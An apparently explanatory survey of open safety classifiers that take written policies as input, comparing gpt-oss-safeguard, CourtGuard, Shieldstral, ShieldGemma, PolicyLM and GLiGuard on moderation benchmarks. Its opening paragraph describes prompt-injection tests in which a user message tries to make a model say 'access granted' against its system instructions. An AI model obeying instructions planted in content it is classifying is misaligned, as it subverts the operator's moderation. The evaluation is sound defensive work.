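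Prompt injection is also a risk, since the policy goes in the system message and the content to classify goes in the user message. OpenAI tested a similar attack in ordinary chat, in which a user message tries to make the model say "access granted" against the system message's instructions. The 120b model passed 73% of these tests and the 20b model 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for the gpt-oss models they are based on. The models may behave differently when classifying content, but operators shouldn't assume that they will ignore instructions in that content.

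### Getting every label right

In its main test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model labelled every policy correctly. This measure is called exact match. The table shows these results along with F1 on two public datasets, all in per cent.

| Model | All labels right | F1, OpenAI Moderation | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
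| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, before this fine-tuning | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, before this fine-tuning | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

Exact match is a strict measure, so a score of 46.3% is less poor than it looks. If a model labels messages under ten policies, is right 95% of the time on each, and makes independent errors, the chance that all ten labels are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Errors are rarely independent, because a confusing message tends to cause several mistakes at once. With the same 95% accuracy, exact match could range from 50%, if no message had more than one error, to 95%, if all the errors fell on the same messages.

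OpenAI does not say how many policies the test used, so readers can't calculate the accuracy per policy. With ten policies and independent errors, 46.3% would mean about 92.6% accuracy on each, and the untuned model's 32.5% would mean about 89.4%. With five policies, 46.3% would mean about 86%. Exact match also combines missed violations and false alarms, which an operator would want to know separately.

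Fine-tuning raised the larger gpt-oss model's score by 13.8 points and the smaller one's by 11.5, while the two untuned models scored almost the same despite their difference in size. Training a model to apply policies therefore helped much more than making it larger. The fine-tuned 20b model's lead of 0.4 points over gpt-5-thinking, a much more general model, is too small to interpret without knowing the size of the test set.

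OpenAI also does not say whether the policies in its internal test, or similar ones, were used in training, so the test may not have measured zero-shot performance on new policies. If they were used, some of the improvement could come from learning how OpenAI's experts interpret OpenAI's rules. OpenAI warns in its guide that each additional policy in the prompt lowers accuracy slightly, so operators with several policies should test them separately as well as together.

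### The same dataset under different policies

On the two public datasets, fine-tuning raised F1 by only 2.5 to 4.2 points. Both gpt-oss-safeguard models scored 82.9% on OpenAI's moderation set, about the same as Safety Reasoner. On ToxicChat they scored 79.3% and 79.9%, slightly below Safety Reasoner and gpt-5-thinking. The 8B Qwen3Guard in loose mode scored similarly on both datasets, so a smaller guard with fixed categories can do as well when its standard happens to match the dataset's.

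For its own moderation set, OpenAI used its internal safety policies, one of which it had adapted to reflect later changes. For ToxicChat, it used a short prompt that staff had written by hand from some of its internal policies. The first test favours OpenAI's models because OpenAI also wrote the rules used to label that dataset.

A later test shows that the models' scores depend heavily on the policy they are given. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) ran both models on the same OpenAI dataset with the policy of their own company, Reflection. F1 was 72.0% for the 20b model and 61.9% for the 120b model, 11 and 21 points below OpenAI's figures. The researchers then removed texts whose labels conflicted with Reflection's policy, as judged by two other language models. OpenAI's annotators had labelled most of these texts harmful. Without them, F1 rose to 83.1% and 74.3%.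 On the full dataset, a model that correctly applied Reflection's policy would therefore have been marked wrong on the texts with conflicting labels.

### When a trained classifier does better

OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples have outperformed gpt-oss-safeguard, and it suggests that training one may be worthwhile for complex risks. In its guide, OpenAI goes further and says that classifiers trained on only thousands of examples will probably do better on a given task. These statements deserve weight because OpenAI uses both kinds of system and has no obvious reason to understate the quality of its new models.

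But OpenAI doesn't say which classifiers it compared, on which categories, or how large the difference was. A company deciding whether to pay for 20,000 labels can't tell from this whether it would gain one point of F1 or twenty. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the better classifiers were encoders or decoders, so its statement is evidence for training on labels but not for either design.

Ovalle and colleagues compared their classifier, Iris Content Guard, with models that received Reflection's policy in the prompt, using 3,195 requests and 4,338 replies. Iris Content Guard is a decoder with two classification heads in place of its text output. It scores 14 fixed categories in a single pass and takes no policy as input. The team trained it on 60,361 examples labelled by a group of language models and another 106,978 for which a larger model supplied probabilities. The last two columns show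 how many harmful items each model caught when it could flag at most 5% of the safe ones.

| Model | F1, requests | F1, replies | Requests caught | Replies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 89.0% | 78.6% | 93.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 76.5% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 35.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 74.7% | 64.7% | 62.3% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 80.3% | 46.6% | 31.0% |

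Iris Content Guard scores 12 to 14 points higher than the two OpenAI models on requests and 21 to 24 points higher on replies, while using about a third of the compute. The smaller OpenAI model generated an average of 1,758 tokens per item.

Models that reason before they answer have particular trouble meeting the 5% limit on false positives. By the time such a model writes its label, its reasoning has usually settled the answer, so nearly all of its scores are close to 0 or 1. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b normally flags 10.1% of safe replies. To get below 5%, the operator has to set a threshold so strict that the model misses most harmful replies. A service with a small review team would therefore find the model hard to adjust.

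Reflection's test favours its own classifier, which was trained on labels made under the same policy. Language models also labelled the test replies, although not the ones that labelled the training data. On public datasets, after texts that conflicted with the policy were removed, the classifier led the two OpenAI models by only 5 to 8 points. It had an advantage there too, because its training data came partly from the training sets of some of the same benchmarks.

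The lead also varies by category. Under the 5% limit, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught more of the harmful requests about hacking (80.6% against 76.3%) and illegal activities (78.2% against 76.4%). With about 100 requests in each category, these differences are only a few requests, but they suggest that labels don't give the same advantage in every category.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much larger general model, nearly matched the F1 of the trained classifier, Iris Content Guard, on requests after reading the same policy. A written policy can therefore give at least a strong model almost enough information to judge requests as well as a trained classifier. However, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used about five times as much compute as Iris Content Guard and was still 9 points behind it on replies.

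### CourtGuard: a debate about the policy

gpt-oss-safeguard needed special training to apply written policies. Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, tried to get the same flexibility from ordinary language models without any training. Their system, published in February 2026, judges a chatbot's reply in four steps:

1. A search tool splits the policy documents into short passages and retrieves the three most similar to the prompt and reply.
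2. One copy of a language model, the attacker, argues that the reply is dangerous or breaks the rules. A second copy, the defender, argues that it is acceptable.
3. They debate for two rounds, and each can respond to the other's arguments.
4. A third copy, the judge, gives the reply two scores from 1 to 3, one for violations of the policy and one for practical danger. A total of 2 or 3 means safe, 4 means borderline, and 5 or 6 means unsafe.

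For example, a reply containing a ready-to-send phishing email might score 3 for breaking the policy and 2 for practical danger. The total of 5 makes it unsafe. If the chatbot has refused, a check for typical refusal phrases marks the reply as safe and skips the debate.

The operator can replace the policy documents without retraining, but the judge's standard instructions also contain fixed rules about danger. A reply that clearly but harmlessly breaks a rule, such as a ban on discussing competitors, would score 3 for the violation and 1 for danger, so it would count only as borderline. An operator with such a rule would have to change the judge's instructions too.

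The table compares CourtGuard, using gpt-oss-20b and two rounds of debate, with two trained guards. The first two columns show averages over eight datasets. The last two cover 850 replies to jailbreaks and ordinary prompts. Three people labelled these replies under the MLCommons policy.

| System | Accuracy, eight datasets | F1, eight datasets | Accuracy, human-labelled replies | F1, human-labelled replies |
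|---|---|---|---|---|
| CourtGuard | 87% | 86% | 91.4% | 90.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 82% | 78% | 91.9% | 90.0% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 84% | 88.5% | 86.9% |

CourtGuard outperforms gpt-oss-safeguard on the eight datasets but ties with it on the human-labelled replies. Suleymanov and colleagues expected the tie because they had given gpt-oss-safeguard a prompt based on the MLCommons rules, which the human labels were also based on.

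On the eight datasets, CourtGuard could consult OpenAI's usage policies as well as the MLCommons policy, while gpt-oss-safeguard had only the MLCommons policy. With the MLCommons policy alone, CourtGuard's accuracy on three of the datasets averaged 83.6%, compared with 87.2% with both policies and about 83.3% for gpt-oss-safeguard. The additional policy therefore explains nearly all of CourtGuard's lead on these three datasets, and the debate adds little.

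ToxicChat also widens CourtGuard's lead in average F1, from about 5 points to about 8. In this comparison, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an F1 of only 32% on ToxicChat, compared with 79.9% in OpenAI's own test. The two tests used different rules, and CourtGuard evaluated replies, whereas ToxicChat's labels describe the user's prompts.

Across all eight datasets, CourtGuard caught 86% of the harmful items and flagged 15% of the safe ones, while gpt-oss-safeguard caught 68% and flagged 8%. An operator who mainly wants to avoid false alarms might still prefer gpt-oss-safeguard.

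The most direct test of a new category used Wikipedia's rules against vandalism, a policy outside the usual lists of harms. Each system had to decide whether an edit was vandalism, such as a pointless sentence about pawns added to a page about chess. On 100 edits, half of them vandalism, CourtGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b were both right on 90%, and the untuned gpt-oss-20b was right on 86%. A difference of four edits is too small to show that either CourtGuard's debate or OpenAI's fine-tuning helped.

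The result shows that decoders can apply a policy with little connection to chatbot safety. But vandalism is an easy case, because Wikipedia's rules are public and the models had probably encountered them in training. A policy with unfamiliar or arbitrary rules would better test whether a model follows the text it is given. The policy document was probably not the only thing changed for this test, since the system's verdicts include "vandalism", a label that its standard instructions don't contain.

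In a second test, CourtGuard judged 33 cases under European privacy and copyright law, and a legal expert agreed with 31 of its verdicts (93.9%). The expert saw the system's reasoning along with each verdict, which may have made agreement more likely.

CourtGuard is slow because judging one reply takes a search and five separate answers from a language model. Suleymanov and colleagues also found that weaker models sometimes don't follow the required format, so the system can't read their verdicts.

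## Shieldstral and PolicyLM: scoring text against a policy in one pass

gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning before every label, which is too slow for live chat. A decoder can instead read a policy and answer with one word, or return a score without generating any text. In August 2026 Mistral AI released Shieldstral, a guard model with 3 billion parameters that treats moderation as a yes/no question about a policy. Google's 2024 guard model ShieldGemma used an earlier form of this design.

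### ShieldGemma: one policy at a time

*ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes three guard models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned from Google's Gemma 2 decoders. The input contains the message, a single policy and the question of whether the message violates that policy. For example, the hate speech policy forbids prompts that contain or seek content promoting hate based on race, religion or other characteristics. To judge a chatbot's reply, the operator adds the reply to the input and uses a version of the policy that forbids the chatbot from generating such content.

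The model answers "Yes" or "No", and the score comes from the likelihoods of these two words, much as in Llama Guard:

score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the log-likelihood, and the operator can adjust T and α. With T = 1, exp(LL(Yes)) is the probability of "Yes". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 when α is zero. Setting α to 0.2 moves the score towards 0.5, to 0.8/1.2 = 0.67. Google's tests used T = 1 and α = 0.

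The instructions also ask for a step-by-step explanation after the verdict. The explanation can't influence the verdict, so an operator can stop generation after the first word. Zeng and colleagues strongly recommend using only the scores, because the model could produce unsafe text if someone chatted with it.

Google trained ShieldGemma on 10,500 mostly synthetic examples under six policies, covering sexual content, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence and obscenity. An overall verdict requires running the model once per policy and taking the highest score. The 9B model reached an AUPRC of 0.907 on OpenAI's moderation set and 0.782 on ToxicChat, compared with 0.847 and 0.626 for the first Llama Guard. Size made little difference, with the 2B model scoring 0.887 and 0.778 and the 27B model 0.886 and 0.811.

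ShieldGemma's F1 depends on the threshold. Google reported F1 at the best threshold for each dataset, and the 9B model scored 69.4 out of 100 on ToxicChat. In Mistral's tests, which used a threshold of 0.5, the same model scored 62.4.

### Shieldstral's three-part input

Shieldstral's input has three parts, labelled "Instruct", "Query" and "Document". The first gives the context and how strict to be, the second asks one yes/no question, and the third contains the text or image to judge. The homework app's rule against hiding vapes might look like this:

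- **Instruct:** You are moderating a homework app for teenagers. Apply a strict standard.
- **Query:** Does this message ask for help with hiding the user's vaping from a parent, carer or teacher?
- **Document:** How long does vape smell stay on a hoodie? Mum's picking me up at four.

Suppose the logit for "yes" is 3.1 and the logit for "no" is 4.3. The score is e^3.1 / (e^3.1 + e^4.3) = 22.2 / 95.9, or 0.23. The message would pass at the standard threshold of 0.5. Since the app's policy requires human review of ambiguous cases, the operator could send every message that scores between 0.2 and 0.5 to a moderator.

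Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* advises operators to ask about one policy per query, so checking ten policies takes ten runs. Reusing earlier computation helps little, because the document comes after the question and a decoder has to process it again whenever the question changes. For a general safety check, an operator can list several harms under "Instruct" and ask only whether the document is unsafe. This takes one run but doesn't show which policy the document broke.

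### Turning incompatible datasets into questions

Public safety datasets use different categories and standards. One might label messages only as toxic or not, while another distinguishes a dozen kinds of harm. A model with fixed outputs would need a single taxonomy that fits them all. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi et al., 2026) avoids this by turning each label into the answer to a question. A violence label becomes a "yes" to "Does this content promote violence?", and a refusal label becomes a "yes" to whether the assistant refused.

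The instruction reflects how strictly each dataset is labeled. For each dataset, the team wrote rules for converting the labels, and a language model produced several phrasings of the instruction. Jailbreak datasets got strict instructions, and datasets on response quality got lenient ones. Two datasets can therefore label a crude joke differently without giving the model contradictory examples. However, the model might learn to associate certain phrasings with certain datasets rather than learn what "strict" means in general.

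The team also asked several questions about the same text. A threat against women might be paired with a general question about harm, one about threats and one about threats against women, all with the answer "yes". It might also be paired with questions about drug dealing or threats against another group, with the answer "no". A model that only recognises unsafe text would get the last two wrong. Meta had a similar aim when it deleted categories from Llama Guard's training inputs, but Shieldstral's training data varies far more in its categories and wording.

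This process produced 45.2 million text examples from public data. There are fewer distinct messages, because many appear with several questions and the team repeated positive examples in different wordings. The team also checked the original labels with a language model and removed examples where the model's output conflicted with the label.

### Rewriting safe text to break one policy but not another

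Public datasets rarely distinguish between closely related policies. To teach these distinctions, the team generated another 4.4 million examples using a list of 73 narrow categories. A language model received a safe text, a target category and a similar category to avoid. It then did three things:

1. It rewrote the text to violate the target category but not the similar one.
2. It wrote a yes/no question about the target category.
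3. It wrote a yes/no question about the similar category.

For example, "Can you help me write to my bank?" might become "Help me write to my neighbour as if I were their bank, so they send me money." For the new request, the answer is "yes" if the question is about fraud or the broader category that contains it, and "no" if the question is about hacking.

This training is meant to help the model handle new policies, since no dataset can include every rule an operator might write. Because the same text gets different answers to different questions, the model may learn to compare a text with a description, and could apply that skill to new descriptions. However, the rewritten text is always harmful in some way, so these examples teach the model to distinguish one harm from another but not to apply exceptions, such as allowing health questions about vaping while blocking advice on hiding it.

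### What the ablation shows

Calvi and colleagues ran an ablation to measure the effect of the rewritten text. They trained models with and without it, then tested them on questions from a taxonomy they had designed separately. The final Shieldstral blends the weights of three models: one trained on all the data (60%), one trained on public data only (30%) and Mistral's general instruction-tuned model (10%).

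The third column of the table is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall. The last row describes a hypothetical classifier that always outputs "yes".

| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 46.0% | about 8% | 62.7% | 61.1 |
| Public data and rewritten text | 95.0% | about 50% | 77.6% | 84.4 |
| Final blend | 85.7% | about 13% | 86.1% | 88.7 |
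| Always "yes" | 100% | 100% | about 63% | about 77 |

Training on the rewritten text raised F1 by 23.3 points, which Calvi and colleagues present as evidence that the model adapts to new policies. But the model also wrongly answered "yes" for about half of the items that broke a different policy, up from about 8%. Much of the F1 gain thus came from answering "yes" more often, even though the training was meant to teach the model to make finer distinctions.

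The final blend is better evidence because it caught almost twice as many violations as the model trained only on public data, with a modest rise in false positives. Blending only the public-data model and the instruction-tuned model raised F1 to just 65.3, so the rewritten text does seem to contribute. The team did not report AUPRC for these models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement a lower threshold would have achieved without the rewritten text.

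The experiment also can't separate the effect of contrasting similar policies from the effect of adding 4.4 million examples. The same language models generated the rewritten training text and this validation set, so part of the gain may come from training on text in the same style. A clearer test would keep the rewritten texts but remove the questions about similar categories.

### Which policies were new

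For their main adaptability test, Calvi and colleagues used different language models and source texts than in training. The test has 52 narrow categories grouped under 12 broad ones. For each question, some texts violate the policy and others violate a similar one. For instance, a question about physical violence comes with some texts about assault and others about kidnapping.

The test policies had new names and scopes, but training had covered their subjects. For example, training included "Guns and Illegal Weapons" and "Indiscriminate Weapons", while the test has "Conventional Weapons" and "WMDs". The team's comparison matches all 12 broad test categories to subjects in the training taxonomy. The test therefore measures how well the model handles new boundaries between harms it was trained on. It has no rule like the ban on discussing a competitor, which Llama Guard 2 failed to apply.

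gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had the highest F1, at 94.1, and Shieldstral scored 91.3. Shieldstral came close with about a seventh of the parameters and a single word of output, while OpenAI's model reasoned at its highest effort setting.

The table shows F1 for several categories. ShieldGemma's result may be the most informative, because Google trained it on only six harms and most of these categories are very different from those six. The table also includes WildGuard as an example of a guard that doesn't take a policy as input.

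| Category | Shieldstral | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | ShieldGemma 9B | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | 92.1 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 45.8 |
| Piracy | 98.2 | 99.6 | 95.3 | 68.8 |
| Plagiarism | 92.7 | 96.6 | 89.5 | 38.1 |
| Voter suppression | 90.1 | 97.5 | 90.3 | 63.5 |
| Brand abuse | 93.9 | 95.0 | 97.9 | 47.7 |
| Defamation | 91.9 | 67.6 | 67.2 | 50.0 |
| Child grooming | 88.5 | 88.4 | 52.8 | 55.6 |

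ShieldGemma was not trained on policies about trade secrets, piracy or plagiarism, yet it scored about as well on them as Shieldstral did after training on tens of millions of examples. This is good evidence that a decoder can classify text zero-shot when the category has a short, clear description. It also suggests that Shieldstral's elaborate training was not essential for these categories, although ShieldGemma is three times larger. The training may have helped more with defamation and child grooming, where ShieldGemma did much worse than Shieldstral.

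These scores probably overstate how well the models would apply a real policy. The language model had instructions to avoid any term related to the policy when generating the texts that should get a "no". A classifier could therefore do well just by recognising the subject, without having to tell a message that reveals a trade secret from one that asks how trade secret law works. That distinction is harder to make and more useful to an operator.

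### Results on ordinary safety tests

Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b both average an F1 of 84.9 across the standard English text benchmarks. The table shows selected scores from Mistral AI, and those for Qwen3Guard are averaged over its strict and loose modes. Aegis v2 succeeds Nvidia's Aegis dataset.

| Test | Shieldstral 3B | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Qwen3Guard 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (prompts) | 84.1 | 79.8 | 75.6 |
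| OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | 81.4 | 84.0 | 74.7 |
| WildGuardTest (prompts) | 88.1 | 87.3 | 88.2 |
| Average of five prompt sets | 87.8 | 86.0 | 84.5 |
| WildGuardTest (replies) | 80.4 | 80.7 | 79.6 |
| BeaverTails (replies) | 85.0 | 83.8 | 85.9 |
| Aegis v2 (replies) | 87.2 | 75.2 | 86.2 |
| Average of six reply sets | 86.0 | 84.5 | 85.9 |
| WildGuardTest (refusals) | 90.3 | 93.9 | 90.1 |
| XSTest (refusals) | 94.6 | 94.9 | 92.6 |

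On replies, Shieldstral leads gpt-oss-safeguard only because of Aegis v2. Without that dataset, gpt-oss-safeguard is about half a point ahead. Mistral also used Aegis v2's validation examples to compare versions of Shieldstral during development, which gave Shieldstral an advantage on this dataset. Mistral kept the datasets' test examples out of training but may have trained on other examples from the same datasets. The scores are therefore weak evidence of zero-shot performance on an unseen dataset.

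OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also detects refusals better than Shieldstral, with an F1 of 93.9 against 90.3 on WildGuardTest. Shieldstral is much weaker on prompts in some languages. Its F1 on Indonesian prompts is 55.5, compared with 78.5 for gpt-oss-safeguard, although the two are within a point of each other on Indonesian responses.

Shieldstral can run on a single GPU with 16 GB of memory, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*. This makes it practical for a service that has a few short policies and needs quick verdicts. The tests used single questions, so they provide little evidence of how well it handles long policies with many exceptions.

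### PolicyLM and other decision models

Shieldstral needs a separate run for each policy. PolicyLM-1.7B, from the moderation company Musubi, scores text against several categories of an operator's policy in one pass, giving each category a score from 0 to 1. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, describe the 1.7-billion-parameter model as fast enough for live chat.

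For the homework app, the categories might be buying, using and hiding a vape. The hoodie message could score 0.02 for buying, 0.10 for using and 0.45 for hiding. The operator can set a separate threshold for each category, for instance to send possible cases of hiding to a moderator and automatically block only clear attempts to buy.

An earlier version, PolicyLM-1B, works similarly. According to Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B*, it can score text against either a fixed list of Nvidia's harm categories or category names and short rules that the operator supplies. It generates no text in either mode.

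Ponak and colleagues explain what PolicyLM-1.7B is for, but do not say whether it is a decoder or an encoder. They also report no test results, so their post gives no evidence that the model follows an unfamiliar policy accurately.

They call PolicyLM a "decision model", meaning that it scores predefined answers instead of writing a reply. The best-known example is Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in early access in September 2026. Developers supply information and typed questions, and Jev returns choices, scores or yes/no answers with probabilities. TypeSafe says this usually takes 70 to 500 milliseconds and costs $0.042 per million input tokens (Witteveen, 2026, *Jev offers a cheaper way to make AI decisions*).

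Vitund built its decision model, *cox-1-3b*, by adding a decision head to a Qwen decoder language model. The head gives a probability for every option of every question in one pass. The model has about 2.9 billion parameters and can't write text. Unlike the heads of OpenAI's 2022 classifier, this head has no fixed set of categories, because the questions and their possible answers are part of the input.

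Zentropi, the company behind CoPE, released CoPE-B-S1, a decision model for moderation, in October 2026. According to Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026), adding policy questions costs little beyond the charge for a longer prompt. Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) compares the model with others on the company's own benchmark of how well models follow a supplied policy. The last column shows the cost of checking a million messages if each check uses 600 input tokens, 500 of them for the policy. It excludes Zentropi's initial free allowance.

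| Model | Policy-following score | Price per million tokens | A million checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 0.777 | $2.500 | $1,500, plus any charge for its reasoning |
| CoPE-B-S1 | 0.766 | $0.010 | $6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.724 | $0.030 | $18, plus any charge for its reasoning |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.622 | $0.042 | $25 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.045 | $0.180 | $108 |

Llama Guard 4's very low score fits the earlier finding that it performed worse than its parent model even when given Bluesky's full policy. The ranking of the other models is less certain because Zentropi designed the benchmark and sells access to CoPE-B-S1, which came a close second to OpenAI's far more expensive gpt-5.4. The table also includes the general gpt-oss-120b rather than the version OpenAI fine-tuned to apply policies.

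Other comparisons raise similar concerns. In *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Geada, Misiura and Cyril, October 2026), Red Hat, which sells software for running AI models, compared Jev with its own guardrails on safety, cost and speed. Musubi helped to publish the guide that recommends where to use PolicyLM, and Mistral ran the main tests of Shieldstral. An operator choosing between these models should test them on its own labelled messages, which would also let it set the thresholds properly. Husain and Saha (2026) warn in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that many people leave the threshold at 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task, which can make performance much worse.

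### Architecture, size and output are separate choices

Safety classifiers can differ in architecture (decoder or encoder), in size, and in whether they generate text or only score answers. People often combine these differences by contrasting large decoders that generate text with small encoders that output scores. The table shows several combinations.

| Model | Architecture | Parameters | Output |
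|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Decoder | 21 billion | Written reasoning, then a label |
| Llama Guard | Decoder | 7 billion | A verdict and category codes |
| Shieldstral | Decoder | 3 billion | A score for one supplied question |
| cox-1-3b | Decoder | 2.9 billion | Scores for several supplied questions |
| Smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream | Decoder | 0.6 billion | Labels from fixed heads |
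| Perspective's 2021 model | Encoder | 0.27 billion | Scores for fixed categories |

Most of gpt-oss-safeguard's delay comes from writing out its reasoning, so its slowness is not a reason to avoid decoders in general. Shieldstral also takes a policy as input but avoids that delay. A small classifier that performs well might itself be a decoder, or might have had more suitable training data, so its result doesn't show that encoders are better. To find out whether architecture matters, researchers would need to train encoders and decoders of similar size on the same examples and have both output scores.

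## GLiGuard: a small encoder that reads category names

Encoder classifiers can also take categories as input. In 2019, four years before Llama Guard, researchers showed that an encoder could score a text against a category for which it had no examples. GLiGuard, which Fastino Labs released in May 2026, applies a faster version of this idea to moderation. Fastino reports that the model is nearly as accurate as decoders at least 23 times larger. The evidence for this is good for prompts, weaker for replies, and very limited for new categories.

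### From entailment to GLiNER2

A text entails a statement if the statement follows from it. *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (Yin, Hay and Roth, 2019) used entailment to classify text. Yin, Hay and Roth turned each label into a statement, such as "this text is about sports", and gave it to the encoder BERT together with the text. The label applied if BERT predicted that the text entailed the statement. BERT had learned entailment from general datasets, so it could score any label that fits into a sentence.

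The model still did much better on labels that had training examples. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned it on five of ten topics from Yahoo's question site. Its accuracy was 70.9% on those five and 52.1% on the other five. A version without the entailment training reached 72.6% and 44.3%, so learning entailment helped only with the new topics.

A combination of three entailment models, given no labelled examples of any topic, scored 48.4% when the statements used the topic's name but only 26.0% when they used its dictionary definition. Encoders have improved since 2019, but the result is still a concern for moderation, where a category's definition matters more than its name.

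The entailment method is slow because the model runs once for every label. GLiNER, an encoder that finds names of people, places and other things in text, avoids this by putting all the types it should look for into a single input. *GLiClass* (Stepanov, Shtopko and colleagues, 2025) adapts the design to classify whole texts, and GLiNER2 combines both tasks in one model.

In *GLiNER2*, Zaratiana, Pasternak and colleagues (2025) found that an entailment classifier running on an ordinary processor took 1.7 seconds with five labels and 16.9 seconds with 50. GLiNER2 took 0.13 and 0.21 seconds. Over seven zero-shot tests of sentiment, topic and intent, GLiNER2 averaged 72% accuracy with 205 million parameters, the entailment classifier averaged 69% with twice as many, and GPT-4o averaged 84%. An encoder can therefore use category names that it receives at run time, although a much larger decoder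 was more accurate.

### How GLiGuard scores a message

GLiGuard has 0.3 billion parameters and covers four tasks: whether a text is safe, whether a reply is a refusal, which of 14 kinds of harm a text involves, and which of 11 jailbreak strategies a prompt uses. *GLiGuard* describes the steps:

1. The software writes the requested tasks out as text. A marker and the task's name open each task, and a second kind of marker precedes each label. The message comes last, after a separator.
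2. The encoder processes everything in one pass. Every token attends to every other, so the numbers it computes at a label's marker depend on that label, the other labels and the whole message.
3. A small network turns the numbers at each marker into one score. It is the same network for every label, so the model has no fixed list of outputs.
4. For tasks with a single answer, softmax converts the scores into probabilities and the highest one wins. For harms and jailbreak strategies, where several labels can apply, the model converts each score separately and returns every label that reaches 0.5.
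5. A rule combines the results into a final verdict.

The design differs most from Llama Guard's in step 2. In a decoder, a category name that comes before the message can't attend to it, so only later tokens can combine information from both.

Suppose a user asks, "How do I get into my flatmate's email without her noticing?" The operator supplies three labels for the harm task: non-violent crime, privacy violation and benign. If their scores are 1.2, 0.4 and −2.0, the probabilities are:

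- non-violent crime: 1/(1 + e^−1.2) = 0.77
- privacy violation: 1/(1 + e^−0.4) = 0.60
- benign: 1/(1 + e^2.0) = 0.12

GLiGuard returns the first two labels. In the same pass, the safety task might give "unsafe" a probability of only 0.40, which alone would let the message through. But the rule makes a prompt unsafe if the harm task returns anything other than "benign", so the final verdict is "unsafe".

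Because labels attend to one another, removing "privacy violation" from the list could change the score for non-violent crime. An entailment classifier avoids this problem by scoring each label in a separate run.

For prompts, the combining rule can only add flags. It raised the average F1 on five prompt sets from 87.0 to 87.7, but all of that gain came from SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, which contain only harmful prompts. On the three sets that include safe prompts, the average fell from 82.0 to 80.6. Fastino chose the rule because it gave the best average on these same test sets. An operator whose traffic is mostly harmless might do better with the safety verdict alone.

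The instructions in the *GLiGuard* code repository describe a rule in which jailbreak labels also trigger a flag. In the paper's tests, that rule averaged 87.3 and lowered F1 on OpenAI's moderation set from 73.0 with the safety verdict alone to 66.9.

### Comparison with six decoders

The table shows F1 scores out of 100. Fastino calls them macro-averaged, but its figures for WildGuard and Qwen3Guard match the harmful-class scores in earlier papers. The prompt average covers OpenAI Moderation, Aegis 2.0, SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench and WildGuardTest. The reply average covers the four reply sets in the last four columns.

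| Guard model | Prompts, average | Replies, average | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard 0.3B | 87.7 | 82.7 | 91.0 | 84.5 | 81.1 | 74.3 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 89.4 | 69.3 | 71.1 | 63.3 | 79.5 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.7 | 84.1 | 87.2 | 70.5 | 86.6 | 92.1 |
| WildGuard 7B | 88.0 | 82.4 | 86.3 | 64.2 | 84.4 | 94.7 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 84.6 | 75.9 | 81.4 | 57.6 | 78.5 | 86.2 |
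| Llama Guard 4 12B | 82.5 | 70.8 | 83.3 | 42.5 | 68.6 | 88.9 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 69.6 | 66.5 | 62.9 | 52.6 | 67.6 | 83.0 |

On prompts, GLiGuard scores within 1.7 points of PolyGuard, the best decoder. It is still fairly close to the top without the two sets that contain only harmful prompts, averaging 80.6, the same as WildGuard, while NemoGuard leads with 83.1.

WildGuard is the most informative comparison because Fastino trained GLiGuard on WildGuardTrain, the same dataset used to train WildGuard. This gives both models an advantage on WildGuardTest, where GLiGuard scores 87.5 and WildGuard 88.9. Their training data isn't identical, because GPT-4.1 added harm and jailbreak labels to GLiGuard's unsafe examples, and Fastino's launch post also mentions synthetic examples for harms that the model confused. Even so, a prompt classifier clearly doesn't need seven billion parameters to get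 most of the benefit of this training data.

Fastino also inspected GLiGuard's mistakes on prompts. The model flagged "What is your least favorite part about family gatherings?" as hate, and it missed some harmful requests inside long fictional stories. Other apparent mistakes came from questionable labels. For example, "How much is a fatal dose?" is labeled safe in the test set, so flagging it counted as an error.

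### Why the reply average is doubtful

GLiGuard averages slightly higher than WildGuard on replies but scores 20 points lower on XSTest, whose safe prompts resemble dangerous ones. The combining rule explains little of this gap, because the safety verdict alone reaches only 75.0 on that benchmark. The model may be reacting to alarming words in harmless replies, as it does with prompts.

GLiGuard's lead on SafeRLHF offsets its lower scores on the other three reply sets. It scores 84.5 on SafeRLHF, 14 points above the next best model, but averages 82.1 on the other three, compared with 88.5 for WildGuard and 88.6 for Qwen3Guard.

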